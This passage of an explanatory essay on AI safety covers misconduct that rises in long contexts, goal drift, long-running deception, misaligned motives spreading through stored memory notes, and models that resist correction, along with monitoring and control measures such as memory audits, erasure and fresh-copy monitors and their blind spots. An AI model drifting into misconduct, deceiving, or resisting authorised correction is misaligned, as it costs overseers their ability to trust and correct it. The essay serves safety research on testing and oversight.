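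An AI shouldn't always keep all its old values. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) notes that new preferences can conflict with earlier ones, so developers have to decide which values to preserve, which to update and which to apply only in certain settings. For example, a hospital assistant might learn from surgeons to be blunt, which is useful in the operating theatre but cruel at a bedside. Someone has to decide whether it should be blunt outside surgery too, and continual learning makes such decisions frequent.

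### Testing, training and monitoring

Developers can test a model at many depths of context instead of only at the start. The overall rate of misconduct is

Σ_d (share of actions at depth d) × (rate of misconduct at depth d)

If a model misbehaves in 0.1 per cent of its actions in short contexts and 5 per cent in long ones, and a fifth of its actions occur in long contexts, its overall rate of misbehaviour is about 1.1 per cent. Testing it only in short contexts would give an estimate of 0.1 per cent, less than a tenth of the overall rate.

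Some researchers already test this way. *When Refusals Fail* uses padding to test the effect of length, while Ding and colleagues use records of real work, which also test the effect of experience. It makes sense to use both, and to measure competence alongside refusals so that a confused model is not mistaken for a safe one.

Training for steadiness is harder to judge. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* suggests that fine-tuning is an effective place to intervene, at least in Google's models, but its alignment tests used single prompts, so they can't show whether the effect lasts through a long session. Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which needs no retraining, to keep models near their usual character. Developers could combine it with grades for conduct late in long sessions, including sessions in which an earlier agent has already gone wrong.

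Both studies of goal drift mention that steadiness has a drawback, because a model that can't hold a goal for long is also bad at carrying out a long deception. Training it to resist all influence would remove that protection and might also make it resist legitimate correction. Developers need a model that ignores a drifted predecessor's example but still changes course when an authorised person tells it to. To test for this, they have to include justified corrections among the pressures they apply to the model.

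Memory needs its own checks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) compares how often models respond unsafely with and without stored records of successful work, and examines the tools that agents make or adopt and later reuse. Redwood Research suggests keeping memories in readable text, repeating audits during use, and dividing memory into independent stores that developers sometimes erase. In the example of the spreading note, erasing a random half of the notes before anyone reads them would cut the average from 1.2 to 0.6, and the motive would die out, but the model would also lose half of its useful notes.

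Another suggestion is to have a fresh copy of the model, without the shared memory, monitor the copy that has it. The fresh copy can't have picked up a motive from notes it has never read. But it may miss a bad action because it lacks the background, and it needs more compute because it can't reuse the other copy's computation. Memory can also make a model safer, so erasing or withholding all of it would be a poor solution. For instance, OpenAI's summaries of earlier warning signs improved ChatGPT's responses in long conversations about self-harm.
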